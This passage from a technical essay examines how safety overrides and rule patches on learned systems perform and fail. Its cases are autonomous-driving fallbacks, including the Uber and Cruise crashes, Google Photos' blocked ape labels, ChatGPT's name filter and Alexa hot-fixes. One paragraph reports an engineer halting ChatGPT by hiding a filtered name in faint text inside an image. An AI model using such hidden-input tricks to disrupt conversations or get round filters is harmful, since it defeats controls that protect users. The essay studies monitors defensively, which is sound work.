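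A log of interventions records why the fallback acted, which the collision rate leaves out. In SafetyNet's simulations, the fallback acted mainly because the planned trajectory left the drivable surface, touched the predicted position of another road user, left too small a gap, changed the steering too abruptly or hit a stationary obstacle.

Vitelli and colleagues then reviewed the interventions by hand to learn why the planner had made these errors. The planner left the drivable surface because it cut corners, and it came too close to buses because it did not account enough for the size of large vehicles. It sometimes failed to yield to oncoming traffic near traffic lights because of the training examples in which the team had moved the car out of position to correct a different weakness. The collision rate alone, 4.6 per 1,000 miles, would not have revealed these faults, because the fallback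 prevented the collisions they would have caused.

However, the log can make a planner look worse than it is. SafetyNet's limits on acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) were often stricter than safety required, to keep the ride comfortable, so some rejected trajectories were uncomfortable rather than unsafe. Recording the severity of each intervention helps. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) separates emergency braking from releasing the throttle, and one of its improvements appears in the log as a shift from the first to the second, which a count of total interventions could have missed.

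A log of interventions can also make a planner look better than it is, because it has no entry for a danger the checks miss. SafetyNet had no rule about how close the car could drive to a lane boundary. In one simulated failure, the fallback layer accepted a trajectory that took the car close to the dividing line, and an oncoming vehicle then suddenly changed speed. By the time the fallback acted, it could not keep a comfortable distance. The log would not show the main mistake, which was accepting that trajectory.

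The percentage of time the fallback has control also doesn't show how often it intervenes. If it has control for 7.9% of an hour, or 4 minutes and 44 seconds, that could be one long stretch behind a badly parked lorry or 95 separate three-second corrections. These would point to very different faults.

*Mosaic* logs the result of the check for each planner at each time step. The rule-based planner failed the check in 0.45% of steps and the learned planner in 0.37%, although their collision counts were almost the same. Both failed in the same step only 0.12% of the time, or in 197 of 166,806 steps. These rates are not comparable with SafetyNet's 7.9%, because Mosaic's check covers only collisions, while SafetyNet's also covers traffic law and comfort.

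### Splitting up the system's failures

A simple equation shows how a planner's failures relate to those of the whole system:

system failures = policy failures × share missed + failures the override adds

The share missed is the proportion of the policy's failures that the override does not prevent. If SafetyNet's fallback added no collisions of its own, the share missed was 4.6 / 91.5, or about 5%. The next table shows how many collisions per 1,000 miles the system would have if either number changed.

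| Planner's collisions | System, 5% missed | System, 20% missed |
|---|---|---|
| 91.5 | 4.6 | 18.3 |
| 45.75 | 2.3 | 9.2 |

Halving the planner's collisions lowers the system's collision rate by only 2.3 per 1,000 miles if the miss share is 5%. In a 1,000-mile test, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. If the miss share rose to 20%, the system would have about 18 collisions per 1,000 miles with the same planner. Halving the planner's collisions would then still leave the system with twice as many collisions as it had with the original planner and a 5% miss share.

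The 5% is approximate because it compares two separate simulations. As with the drones, the first correction puts the car on a different path, and it meets different traffic from then on. Without the fallback, the planner can drift into unfamiliar situations after its first mistake and make more mistakes there. Those later collisions count in the ratio as failures the fallback caught, although they would never have happened with the fallback on.

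The comparison also depends on whether collisions are counted in total or per kilometre. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) adds a layer to a learned planner that adjusts its trajectories and tests them for collisions. Over 220 simulated routes, collisions fell from 117 to 97, so 83% remained. Per kilometre, they fell from 8.19 to 5.62, so 69% remained. The two percentages differ because the car with the added layer got further along its routes and so had more opportunities to crash.

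### When a better planner makes the car less safe

The share of a planner's mistakes that the override misses depends on which mistakes the planner makes. Engineers would like to test the override thoroughly once, then multiply that share by the failure rate of each new planner, but *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) calls this solution illusory because the share can change with the planner.

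They tested it with a simulated car that learned to drive by reinforcement learning, saving five versions of the policy as training went on. The override was an emergency brake that used laser measurements of the surroundings. To make sure that both tests covered the same situations, they proceeded as follows:

1. The policy drives a route by itself until it crashes or arrives, and the program records every action.
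2. If it crashed, the program replays the same actions under the same conditions.
3. The emergency brake becomes active two seconds before the known crash.
4. If the car avoids the crash, the brake has caught that failure.

This avoids the problem with SafetyNet's ratio, because the brake is tested on exactly the failures that the policy produced. The table shows two of the five versions in heavy traffic.

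| Policy | Crashes per km, no brake | Share missed | Crashes per km, with brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second version | 0.69 | 25% | 0.17 |
| Fifth version | 0.51 | 40% | 0.20 |

Without the brake, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second, but with the brake it crashed 18% more often. Training had removed many of the mistakes that the brake was good at catching, so a larger share of the remaining mistakes were hard for it to catch. An engineer who assumed that the brake always missed the same share of mistakes would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth version with the brake, averaged over four levels of traffic, but the actual rate was 0.174.

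These cars crashed every kilometre or two without the brake, and all five versions came from one training run. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, without estimating how often it does. The result is enough to invalidate a safety argument that relies on a miss share measured on an earlier version, and they recommend retesting the whole system whenever the learned part changes.

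SafetyNet's comparison suggests that the opposite can also happen, with an immature planner making an override look better than it will with a mature one. Suppose the 5-hour planner had 400 collisions per 1,000 miles. If the override missed 5% of them, the system would have 20. If the system actually had about 5, the override would have missed close to 1%, presumably because an immature planner's errors, such as driving off the road, are easier to detect than a mature planner's, such as misjudging the length of a bus.

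### Shared blind spots and added failures

An override can also miss failures because it relies on the same faulty perception as the policy. Shu, Hong and Guo (2026), in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*, added hand-written rules to a frozen camera-only planner. The rules keep a standing car in place, release it when the vehicle ahead moves off, stop it behind obstacles and keep it on the road. They reduced the number of scenes with an at-fault collision or road exit by only 13%, from 103 to 90 out of 3,625.

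Most of those incidents were road exits, often by only a few decimetres. The rule against leaving the road compared the planned trajectory with a map that the planner had produced from camera images, and that map usually did not show the edge the car was about to cross. The rule acted in only 27 of 113 exits. SafetyNet's layer had a detailed map made in advance, which may partly explain why it caught so much more.

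Training worked better than checking here. Shu and colleagues retrained the last part of the planner with a penalty for coming too close to the road's edge, using an accurate map as the label. The car did not need this map while driving. With the retrained part and some further rules, incidents fell to 45.

The same rules also added failures, the last term of the equation. In 76 scenes, they held the car at a standstill and the vehicle behind ran into it. Letting the car creep forward when the road ahead was clear reduced this to 39. The following vehicles were replaying recorded movements and could not brake, so the number would be lower in real traffic. These collisions did not affect the car's score, because it was not at fault.

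SafetyNet's simulation had the opposite bias. Other vehicles could slow down to avoid a collision, so a needless emergency stop by the fallback would seldom have caused one. Terrosi and colleagues excluded added failures by activating the brake only when a crash was already imminent. All three studies therefore give poor estimates of this term, although fixed rules have contributed to real crashes.

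The basic rules also affected how far the car got, because they held it back. Whether they were worth having depended on the mix of scenes. In Shu and colleagues' 3,625 scenes, they lowered the average score from 0.936 to 0.924, because the car stood still when the human drivers in the recordings had moved off. On the official test set of 1,000 other scenes, the same rules raised the score from 0.921 to 0.971.

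### Waymo's AI-based validation layer

Checks like SafetyNet's remain common, but neural networks now do some of the checking. Pini, Perone and colleagues (2022), also at Woven Planet, proposed a single network that predicts several possible futures for the car and other road users, and argued that planners should use such predictions to improve safety.

Waymo's driverless taxis use a learned planner and a separate onboard validation layer. In August 2026, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* described this layer as "AI-based". The layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. The limits are fixed, but the checking uses reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

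A learned check could recognise dangers that nobody has written a rule for, but it is harder to inspect and may fail in the same situations as the planner. Waymo's earlier post *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) explains that one large model produces both the car's trajectories and signals for validating them. Waymo calls the validation layer independent but does not specify how much it relies on those signals. If it relies on them heavily, both the planner and the check could miss an object that the model fails to represent, like the road edges in Shu and colleagues' simulations.

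Waymo publishes results for the complete system. The December post reports more than a ten-fold reduction in serious-injury crashes compared with human drivers, over well over 100 million driverless miles. This is the figure that matters to passengers and pedestrians. Neither post includes how often the validation layer rejects trajectories, why it rejects them, or the planner's crash rate without the layer.

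The closest Waymo has come to a planner-only result is a remark by Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, he said the company had found that pure end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into driving commands, could not meet its safety bar at its operating scale. The remark included no figures, and a pure end-to-end system is a different design from Waymo's current planner with the validation layer switched off.

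### NVIDIA's two parallel systems

NVIDIA's driving software, which is in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, runs two systems in parallel. An end-to-end AI system does the core driving, and a classical safety system adds what NVIDIA describes as redundancy and guardrails. According to NVIDIA's product page, the classical system has its own safety-certified perception and planning. This could help it avoid some of the AI system's mistakes, provided the two do not fail on the same sensor data.

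According to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), the car chooses the safer and more comfortable of the two systems' paths. Sarah Tariq, NVIDIA's vice president of autonomous driving software, said this is usually the AI's path but gave no percentage.

Even a percentage would need some explanation, because a system can use the AI's path most of the time even if the AI seldom has the better plan. *Mosaic* also chooses between a learned and a rule-based planner, and it followed the learned one in 71.2% of time steps. But the learned planner scored higher in only 18.6% of steps. The two planners tied in 52.6%, and the designers had chosen to break ties in favor of the learned planner. The rule-based planner scored higher in the remaining 28.8%.

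NVIDIA's published evidence is also about the complete vehicle. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani reports that the CLA had the highest overall score of the 49 models that the European safety organisation Euro NCAP tested in 2025. That score combines protection in a crash with features such as automatic emergency braking and lane keeping, so it does not measure the separate contributions of the AI system, the classical system and the car's bodywork. Kani also lists certifications of NVIDIA's software and development processes, but gives no intervention rate and no results for the AI system alone.

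Some companies publish figures on human intervention. PlusAI's *Our Commitment to Safety* charts the share of autonomous trips that needed no help from a remote operator or an onboard safety driver. This share doesn't count interventions by the vehicle's own safety rules, so a trip in which those rules braked the vehicle twenty times could still qualify as needing no help.

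## Fixed rules in two self-driving crashes: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Investigators have documented two crashes in which a fixed rule played a part. In Tempe, Arizona, a rule in Uber's test car held back emergency braking for one second before the car killed a pedestrian. In San Francisco, a rule made a Cruise robotaxi pull over after a collision with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

### Tempe: detected early, recognised late

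On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software approached a woman pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

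| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Alternating between the two above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
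| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected her in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. When it briefly kept one label, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

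The NTSB mentions machine learning only in general terms and does not identify which of Uber's modules were learned. Classifying objects from camera and laser data is usually learned. But discarding an object's history and leaving out jaywalkers were design choices, so engineers' decisions contributed to the bad predictions as well as to what the car did next.

### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and only emergency braking remained. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to brake harder than 7 m/s² or to increase its braking by more than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, a rule called action suppression blocked braking for one second while the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take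 over during that second.

Uber had added the rule because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and without the rule the car would have manoeuvred violently to avoid them. Uber relied on the human operator as the fallback, but the car did not alert her when the suppression began.

After that one second, another rule applied. If the permitted braking could still prevent the collision, the car braked. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact.

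In Tempe, the suppression lasted until 0.2 seconds before impact. By then the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, so the car sounded its alert and began a plan to slow gradually. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable in a system under development, but objected to combining it with a rule against braking for a crash the car could no longer avoid.

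### Would earlier braking have prevented the crash?

The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact when the software recognised the emergency. It was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second. At constant braking, the stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration:

Uber's limit, 7 m/s²: 19.3² / (2 × 7) = 26.6 metres

the most the car and road allowed, about 9 m/s²: 19.3² / (2 × 9) = 20.7 metres

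Uber's limit on the build-up mattered too, because at 5 m/s² per second the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². These are rough impact speeds for different kinds of braking, all starting at 1.2 seconds:

| Braking | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Within both of Uber's limits | 31–35 mph |
| Same 7 m/s² limit, build-up four times as fast | 22–23 mph |
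| Full braking with no delay | Stops 1 to 2 metres short |

The ranges depend on whether the braking starts from zero deceleration or from the gentle slowing already under way for a planned right turn. A brake delay of a tenth of a second would eliminate the margin in the last row.

Removing action suppression alone would have changed little, because the second rule would still have prevented hard braking. The main difference would have been an alert one second earlier. To make the crash much less severe, Uber would have had to change both rules and the build-up limit.

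Slowing a car can prevent a collision by giving the pedestrian time to walk clear. Volvo simulated its factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had disabled, with 20 variations of the woman's movement. The brakes came on 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. The car missed her in 17 cases and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have worked. Uber had disabled the system because its radars and Volvo's could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module could not prioritise conflicting commands.

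Recognising the pedestrian earlier would have helped most. Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, which classified her correctly from 88 metres away, started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. Since Uber had changed the software after studying this crash, the result is weak evidence that it would handle other unusual crossings.

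When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber had removed action suppression, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash, and raised the braking build-up limit to 20 m/s² per second. The new software kept an object's history when its classification changed and accounted for jaywalkers. Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on and moved its own radars to a different frequency. It reported no increase in false emergency braking, but it was now testing on a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash. In December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving developer.

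### San Francisco: a pull-over with a person under the car

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in the lane next to one of them hit a pedestrian and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi braked but hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. According to the timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which was assembled from the investigation documents, it started moving again about a twentieth of a second later. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

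The investigation Cruise (2024) released contains a partly redacted analysis by Exponent, an engineering firm. The robotaxi used a deep-learning model to predict how other road users would move. Its planning accounted for whether the other car or the pedestrian would cross its path, but not whether they would hit each other. After a collision, a separate protocol selected a response based on the type of object, the place of impact and the estimated severity.

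Exponent traced the second movement to a wrong input to that protocol. The front bumper had hit the pedestrian, but the software recorded a side impact. According to a passage of the analysis quoted in The Autopian's *Internal report shows Cruise didn't think its robotaxi dragging a pedestrian*, only her raised leg was in view of the relevant laser sensors just before impact, so the tracking software placed her beside the car. The protocol called for an emergency stop after a front impact, but a stop in the outermost lane after the side impact the software had recorded.

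The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. Both errors were needed to set the car moving:

| Recorded impact | Map of the lane edge | Response under the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Front (correct) | Right or wrong | Emergency stop |
| Side (wrong) | Right | Already in an acceptable place to stop |
| Side (wrong) | Wrong | Pull over, as happened |

The software also no longer identified her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference to the response because the protocol treated every object that was not a vehicle as a person. The protocol had no equivalent precaution for uncertainty about where that person was.

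The car would have stayed still if its inputs had been correct, but the fixed response was also a poor choice for such an uncertain situation. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and found it already pulling over. Koopman argues that after such a collision, a car should not move until everyone nearby has been located, including anyone underneath. Exponent's comparison with a human driver supports this view, since it found that an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

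Another fixed rule ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, so one wheel turned at a different rate from the others, and the mismatch triggered a stop. Without this rule, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet in search of a place to pull over. Because the rule relied on wheel-speed sensors, it worked even though the tracking had failed.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the post-collision manoeuvre as intended to minimise safety risks and other disruption. Koopman speculates that criticism of robotaxis stranded in traffic may have encouraged the design. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles in total, so ordinary driving was unlikely to expose the fault. The company changed the collision software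 and said that an updated car would have stayed where it was.

California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut its workforce by 24%. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

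### Why the rules failed together with perception

Uber wrote action suppression to contain perception errors by allowing time to check a detected hazard, but that check relied on the same perception system. In the system's data, a false alarm appears as a sudden hazard, and a real pedestrian looks much the same if the software has failed to track her movements until the last moment.

Late recognition also made the rule more likely to apply, and in this case the rule blocked braking because perception had already failed for several seconds. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres from her. Stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of about 4 m/s² if the brakes act at once, or a little over 5 m/s² with Uber's gradual build-up. Both are below the 7 m/s² threshold, so the car could have braked without triggering the suppression if the software had predicted her path correctly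 at that point.

The connection is weaker in the Cruise crash, because faulty tracking was not the reason cars blocked traffic. But a rule for the moments after a collision often applies when tracking is least reliable. A person touching the car or lying under it can be out of view of the car's laser sensors, and the collision may be a sign that the software had misjudged something.

A backup that shares its inputs with the main system adds much less protection than its own failure rate suggests. Suppose perception misjudges one hazard in 1,000, and a backup with separate sensors fails on one in 100. If the failures are independent, both systems fail on one hazard in 100,000. If the backup relies on the main system's perception, it could fail every time perception does, so both could fail on one hazard in 1,000. In the breakdown used for SafetyNet, relying on the same perception raises the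 share of failures that the override misses, whereas the dragging in San Francisco was a failure that the override added.

### The case for holding back

Needless hard braking is dangerous as well. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not attribute these to sudden braking, but they show the risk from traffic behind a test car.

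Cruise had trouble with a rule that braked too readily. In an earlier recall report, Cruise described how a safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard during a left turn across oncoming traffic because the software predicted a severe front-end collision. The company counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across oncoming traffic. In December 2022 the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Cruise cars that braked inappropriately hard or became immobilised, which it closed in August 2024, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024). The investigation was therefore already open at the time of the 2023 crash, ten months after it began, when a Cruise car moved although it should have stayed still.

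False alarms can also far outnumber real emergencies. If a car meets one real emergency every 100,000 miles and one false alarm every 1,000, a one-second check that caught every false alarm would prevent a hundred needless emergency stops for each necessary stop it delayed. Test drives would then mostly show the check's benefit. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash.

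At 43 mph, a car travels 19 metres during a one-second delay. A designer can shorten that distance by having the car brake moderately while the software checks the hazard and alert the operator when the check starts. Uber's rule did neither. For the pull-over rule, Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff before moving, though this would have blocked the lane for a little longer.

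## Rule patches on consumer products: a photo labeller and a voice assistant

Uber dropped its one-second delay before it resumed testing nine months after the Tempe crash. Consumer products can keep such rules much longer. In 2015 Google added a rule to its photo app that was still in place eight years later. The rule is a patch, an override that engineers add after someone finds a fault. A patch can quickly end the visible error without changing the learned policy underneath.

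### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

Google Photos sorts and searches people's pictures with an image classifier, a learned policy that assigns labels such as "dog" or "beach" to each photo. Soon after the app launched in May 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". The error repeated a centuries-old racist insult. Google apologised and stopped using the label. A Google executive also promised "longer-term fixes", including better recognition of dark-skinned faces, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023).

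In The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023), two former Google employees blamed training data with too few photos of Black people and said Google had asked too few employees to try the feature before launch.

The newspaper tested the app's search with 44 images. Five years earlier, WIRED had used 40,000 for *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018).

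| Search term | WIRED, 2018 | The New York Times, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | Nothing | Nothing |
| Chimpanzee | Nothing | Nothing |
| Monkey | Nothing | Nothing |
| Baboon | Found | Nothing |
| Orangutan | Found | Nothing |
| Lemur | Not reported | Found |

In 2018 Google confirmed that it was blocking "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey". By 2023 the block had grown, and Google no longer let its photo app label anything as a monkey or ape, because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Apple's photo app had almost the same gaps, and Apple declined to comment.

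There is less evidence from 2026. Google has combined the older search with its Gemini models, and *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) reports complaints that the new search struggles to find a monkey at the zoo. This could be due to the old block or to the new search working badly in general.

Google Photos still blocks some search terms. A user found that searches for "weed" and "cannabis" returned nothing, while "hemp" brought up the same kind of pictures, according to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026).

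### What the block hides

Suppose one version of the classifier labels 1 in 10,000 photos of people as gorillas, and the next version only 1 in 10 million. If the label is blocked, users see neither version's errors. They also see no correct gorilla labels, even if the newer version recognises every gorilla. Users therefore cannot tell whether the classifier has improved.

When the Times journalists showed a photo of a gorilla to Google Lens, a separate tool that searches the web with a photo, it didn't name the animal but returned pictures of other gorillas. Lens can evidently match one gorilla to another, but this doesn't show how often it would mistake a person for one. Google told the newspaper that it had improved its technology with more diverse images, but it never let users judge the result.

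Even changing the list of labels can alter a model's visible errors. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports tests of CLIP, a model that matches images to text. CLIP put 4.9% of face images into one of four classes: animal, chimpanzee, gorilla or orangutan. For people aged 20 or under, the share was 14%. When the researchers added "child" to the list of labels, without changing the model, CLIP put far fewer young people in the animal classes.

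Finding out whether a classifier has improved requires testing it with the sensitive labels switched on. Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues at Meta ran such a test in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024). They took face images from videos of 5,567 people and had each model pick the five best labels from about a thousand. A result counted as harmful if most of the five were apes, monkeys, pigs or cockroaches. BLIP-2, a newer model than CLIP, gave harmful results for 44.5% of images of people with the darkest skin and 6.7% of images of those with the lightest. The rates are this high partly because only two labels on the list, "people" and "face", plainly meant a human.

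BLIP-2 scored better than CLIP on standard image tests, but the gap between skin tones was about sevenfold for BLIP-2 and threefold for CLIP. General progress in image recognition is therefore poor evidence that this fault has gone. More recently, Mithila (2026), in *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models*, found that Google's open model Gemma 3 mistook an elderly man for an animal when his portrait was rotated, though this example involves only one picture.

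A block also covers only the words on its list. In *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes*, Kayser-Bril tested Google Vision, an online labelling service, with two versions of a cartoon. The service added the label "Mammals" only to the version with darker-skinned characters, although the label applies to all humans.

The most obvious loss is that people cannot search for their own pictures of apes from a zoo or a safari. How much a missing label matters depends on the product. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), Katzman, Wang and colleagues suggest that a social media company might remove labels associated with social groups to avoid insulting people, while the makers of a tool that describes photos to blind users might accept some wrong labels because leaving a group out would be worse.

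### Names that ended ChatGPT conversations

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that the name "David Mayer" ended their conversations with an error message. 404 Media found that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley, did the same. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (Ars Technica, 2024) attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that stopped the model's output before it reached the user.

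The filter probably began with Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had claimed that Hood went to prison for bribery, when in fact he had exposed misconduct by others. He threatened to sue, and in April 2023 OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica infers that complaints about invented claims led to most of the other blocks too. OpenAI did not explain the blocks, except to say that one of its tools had blocked "David Mayer" by mistake. It lifted that block within about a week, while five other names still ended conversations.

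The model's fault was inventing claims about a person, but the rule blocked the person's name, so it also stopped true statements. A teacher with a student called David Mayer could not use ChatGPT to sort the class list. The rule also let outsiders interrupt a conversation. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, hid the name in faint letters in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture.

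The filter did not apply to OpenAI's API, which developers use to access its models. Outsiders could therefore make a rough comparison of answers with and without the filter by asking the API about the same person, provided it ran the same model with similar settings. Google Photos has no equivalent unfiltered service for testing its blocked labels.

### How reported faults enter training at Amazon

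A team at Amazon Alexa AI set out to make such patches temporary. *Scalable and Safe Remediation of Defective Actions in Self-Learning Conversational Systems* (Ahuja, Kachuee and colleagues, 2023) describes a voice assistant whose learned policy sends each request to a "skill", such as a music service or a weather forecast. The policy regularly retrains on logs of past requests, with a reward based on measures of user satisfaction. An update can raise the average reward and still cause the assistant to start mishandling a few kinds of request.

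When users report that a voice assistant is choosing the wrong skill, engineers first write a hot-fix, a rule that overrides the policy for the affected requests. For example, an update might start sending customers who say "play rain" to the weather forecast instead of sleep sounds. The hot-fix could send every request containing "rain" to sleep sounds whenever the policy picks the forecast. This works immediately, but it also plays sleep sounds for people who ask whether it will rain. If the next update sends "play rain" to a radio station, the hot-fix no longer applies and customers get the wrong skill again.

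Because updates can make a rule's conditions out of date in this way, Ahuja and colleagues consider hot-fixes unreliable both for preventing a fault's return and as a long-term remedy. They use the reported cases to retrain the policy:

1. Experts store each case as one or more samples. A regression sample records the wrong choice, such as "play rain" going to the forecast. A progression sample records the right one.
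2. The training program gives wrong choices the lowest possible reward and right choices the highest, whatever the satisfaction measures were.
3. It adds some of these samples to every batch of ordinary training data. To get more out of so few cases, it makes 20 variants of each by adding random noise to the network's internal representation of the request.
4. It combines the two kinds of data in one loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The reported cases get a weight of 20% and the ordinary data 80%.

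For a single sample, the loss in the team's simplified account is:

loss = −reward × new policy's probability of the choice / old policy's probability of it

Suppose rewards run from −1 to 1 and the old policy sent "play rain" to the forecast with a probability of 0.8. The loss starts at 0.8 / 0.8 = 1. If the new policy lowers that probability to 0.2, the loss falls to 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so training moves the policy away from the wrong choice. Without the noise, the policy did poorly on reported cases that the team had kept out of training.

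### A release gate for individual cases

Before a new policy goes live, the program replays every stored sample through it. The policy fails a regression sample if its most likely choice repeats the recorded mistake, and fails a progression sample if that choice differs from the recorded correct choice. For each sample, the program reports how certain the result is. It also reports the sample's eligibility, which is the probability that the policy, rather than a hot-fix, will handle the request.

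A failure reaches customers only if the policy makes the mistake and no hot-fix takes over. The program doesn't know how often the two coincide, so it uses the smallest overlap that the two probabilities allow:

smallest overlap = certainty of failure + eligibility − 1

The gate blocks the release if this number exceeds a threshold. The table uses a threshold of 0.5, chosen only for illustration.

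| Certainty of failure | Eligibility | Smallest overlap | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.04 | Allows release |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Blocks release |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Skips the sample |

Ahuja and colleagues chose the smallest overlap to avoid blocking releases needlessly, which makes the gate lenient. In the last row, the true overlap could be as high as 0.5, so up to half of such requests could go wrong without triggering the gate.

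When the gate blocks a release, operators change the hot-fix until the release passes. A policy can therefore go live while it still makes the old mistake, as long as a rule catches it. Engineers can still see this masking because the report lists the policy's own result separately from the hot-fix's coverage, whereas Google's block gives users no such breakdown.

### What the Alexa results support

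The team had about 50 samples from 10 to 15 reported faults, and roughly 90 million ordinary samples. They used two-thirds of the reported samples for training and the rest for testing. One update corrected 70% of the training samples that the earlier policy had failed. It corrected 71.42% of the regression samples in that group and 66.6% of the progression samples. Those percentages match 5 out of 7 and 2 out of 3, so the 70% may be based on as few as ten failures.

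The new policy also handled all the held-out samples correctly, but there were only about 17 of them, and they came from the same faults as the training samples. The test therefore shows that the policy can learn a reported fault from a few examples, but not that it would avoid a fault nobody has reported. Ahuja and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the corresponding hot-fixes could be retired, but they don't report how many were.

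Retraining had almost no measured effect on other requests. In a live test with customers, the average reward was 87.81% with the ordinary policy and 87.80% with the retrained one, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.4). However, this average covers all traffic, so the test cannot rule out a new fault in a small group of requests. The team developed its method because averages can hide such faults.

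The method also needs ongoing maintenance. Experts have to decide which cases to store, and the team found it hard to tell when an old sample no longer mattered. For example, after a skill was discontinued, an answer stored as correct could be wrong.

### When a patch is the better choice

Patches are faster than retraining. Each training run at Amazon took 14 to 16 hours on 32 graphics processors, after experts had collected and checked the cases. Even the Amazon team relies on hot-fixes to protect customers in the meantime.

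A patch also offers a certainty that training cannot. If the app never uses the label "gorilla", it cannot apply it to a person. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while". She told the Times that people seldom need to label a gorilla, whereas a single mistake can do great harm. But the certainty covers only the blocked word, as the "Mammals" label shows.

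The case for a patch is strongest when a harmful error is too rare to measure. If a billion users each had 1,000 photos of people, a classifier that made one such error per billion photos would still mislabel 1,000 photos. To be 95% confident that the error rate was below one in a billion, Google would need to test about 3 billion photos of people and find no errors. The Alexa results suggest that a few examples can be enough to correct a reported fault, but they cannot show that the error rate is this low.

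Rarity does not, however, require blocking every ape label. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) suggests a narrower rule, requiring more confidence before mentioning an animal when the picture also shows a person. This would keep most of the protection for family photos and make pictures of apes alone searchable again. But as in the Uber crash, the rule relies on the perception it is meant to correct. If the model mistakes a person for a gorilla and detects no person in the picture, the stricter threshold does not apply.

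### Keeping a patch from becoming permanent

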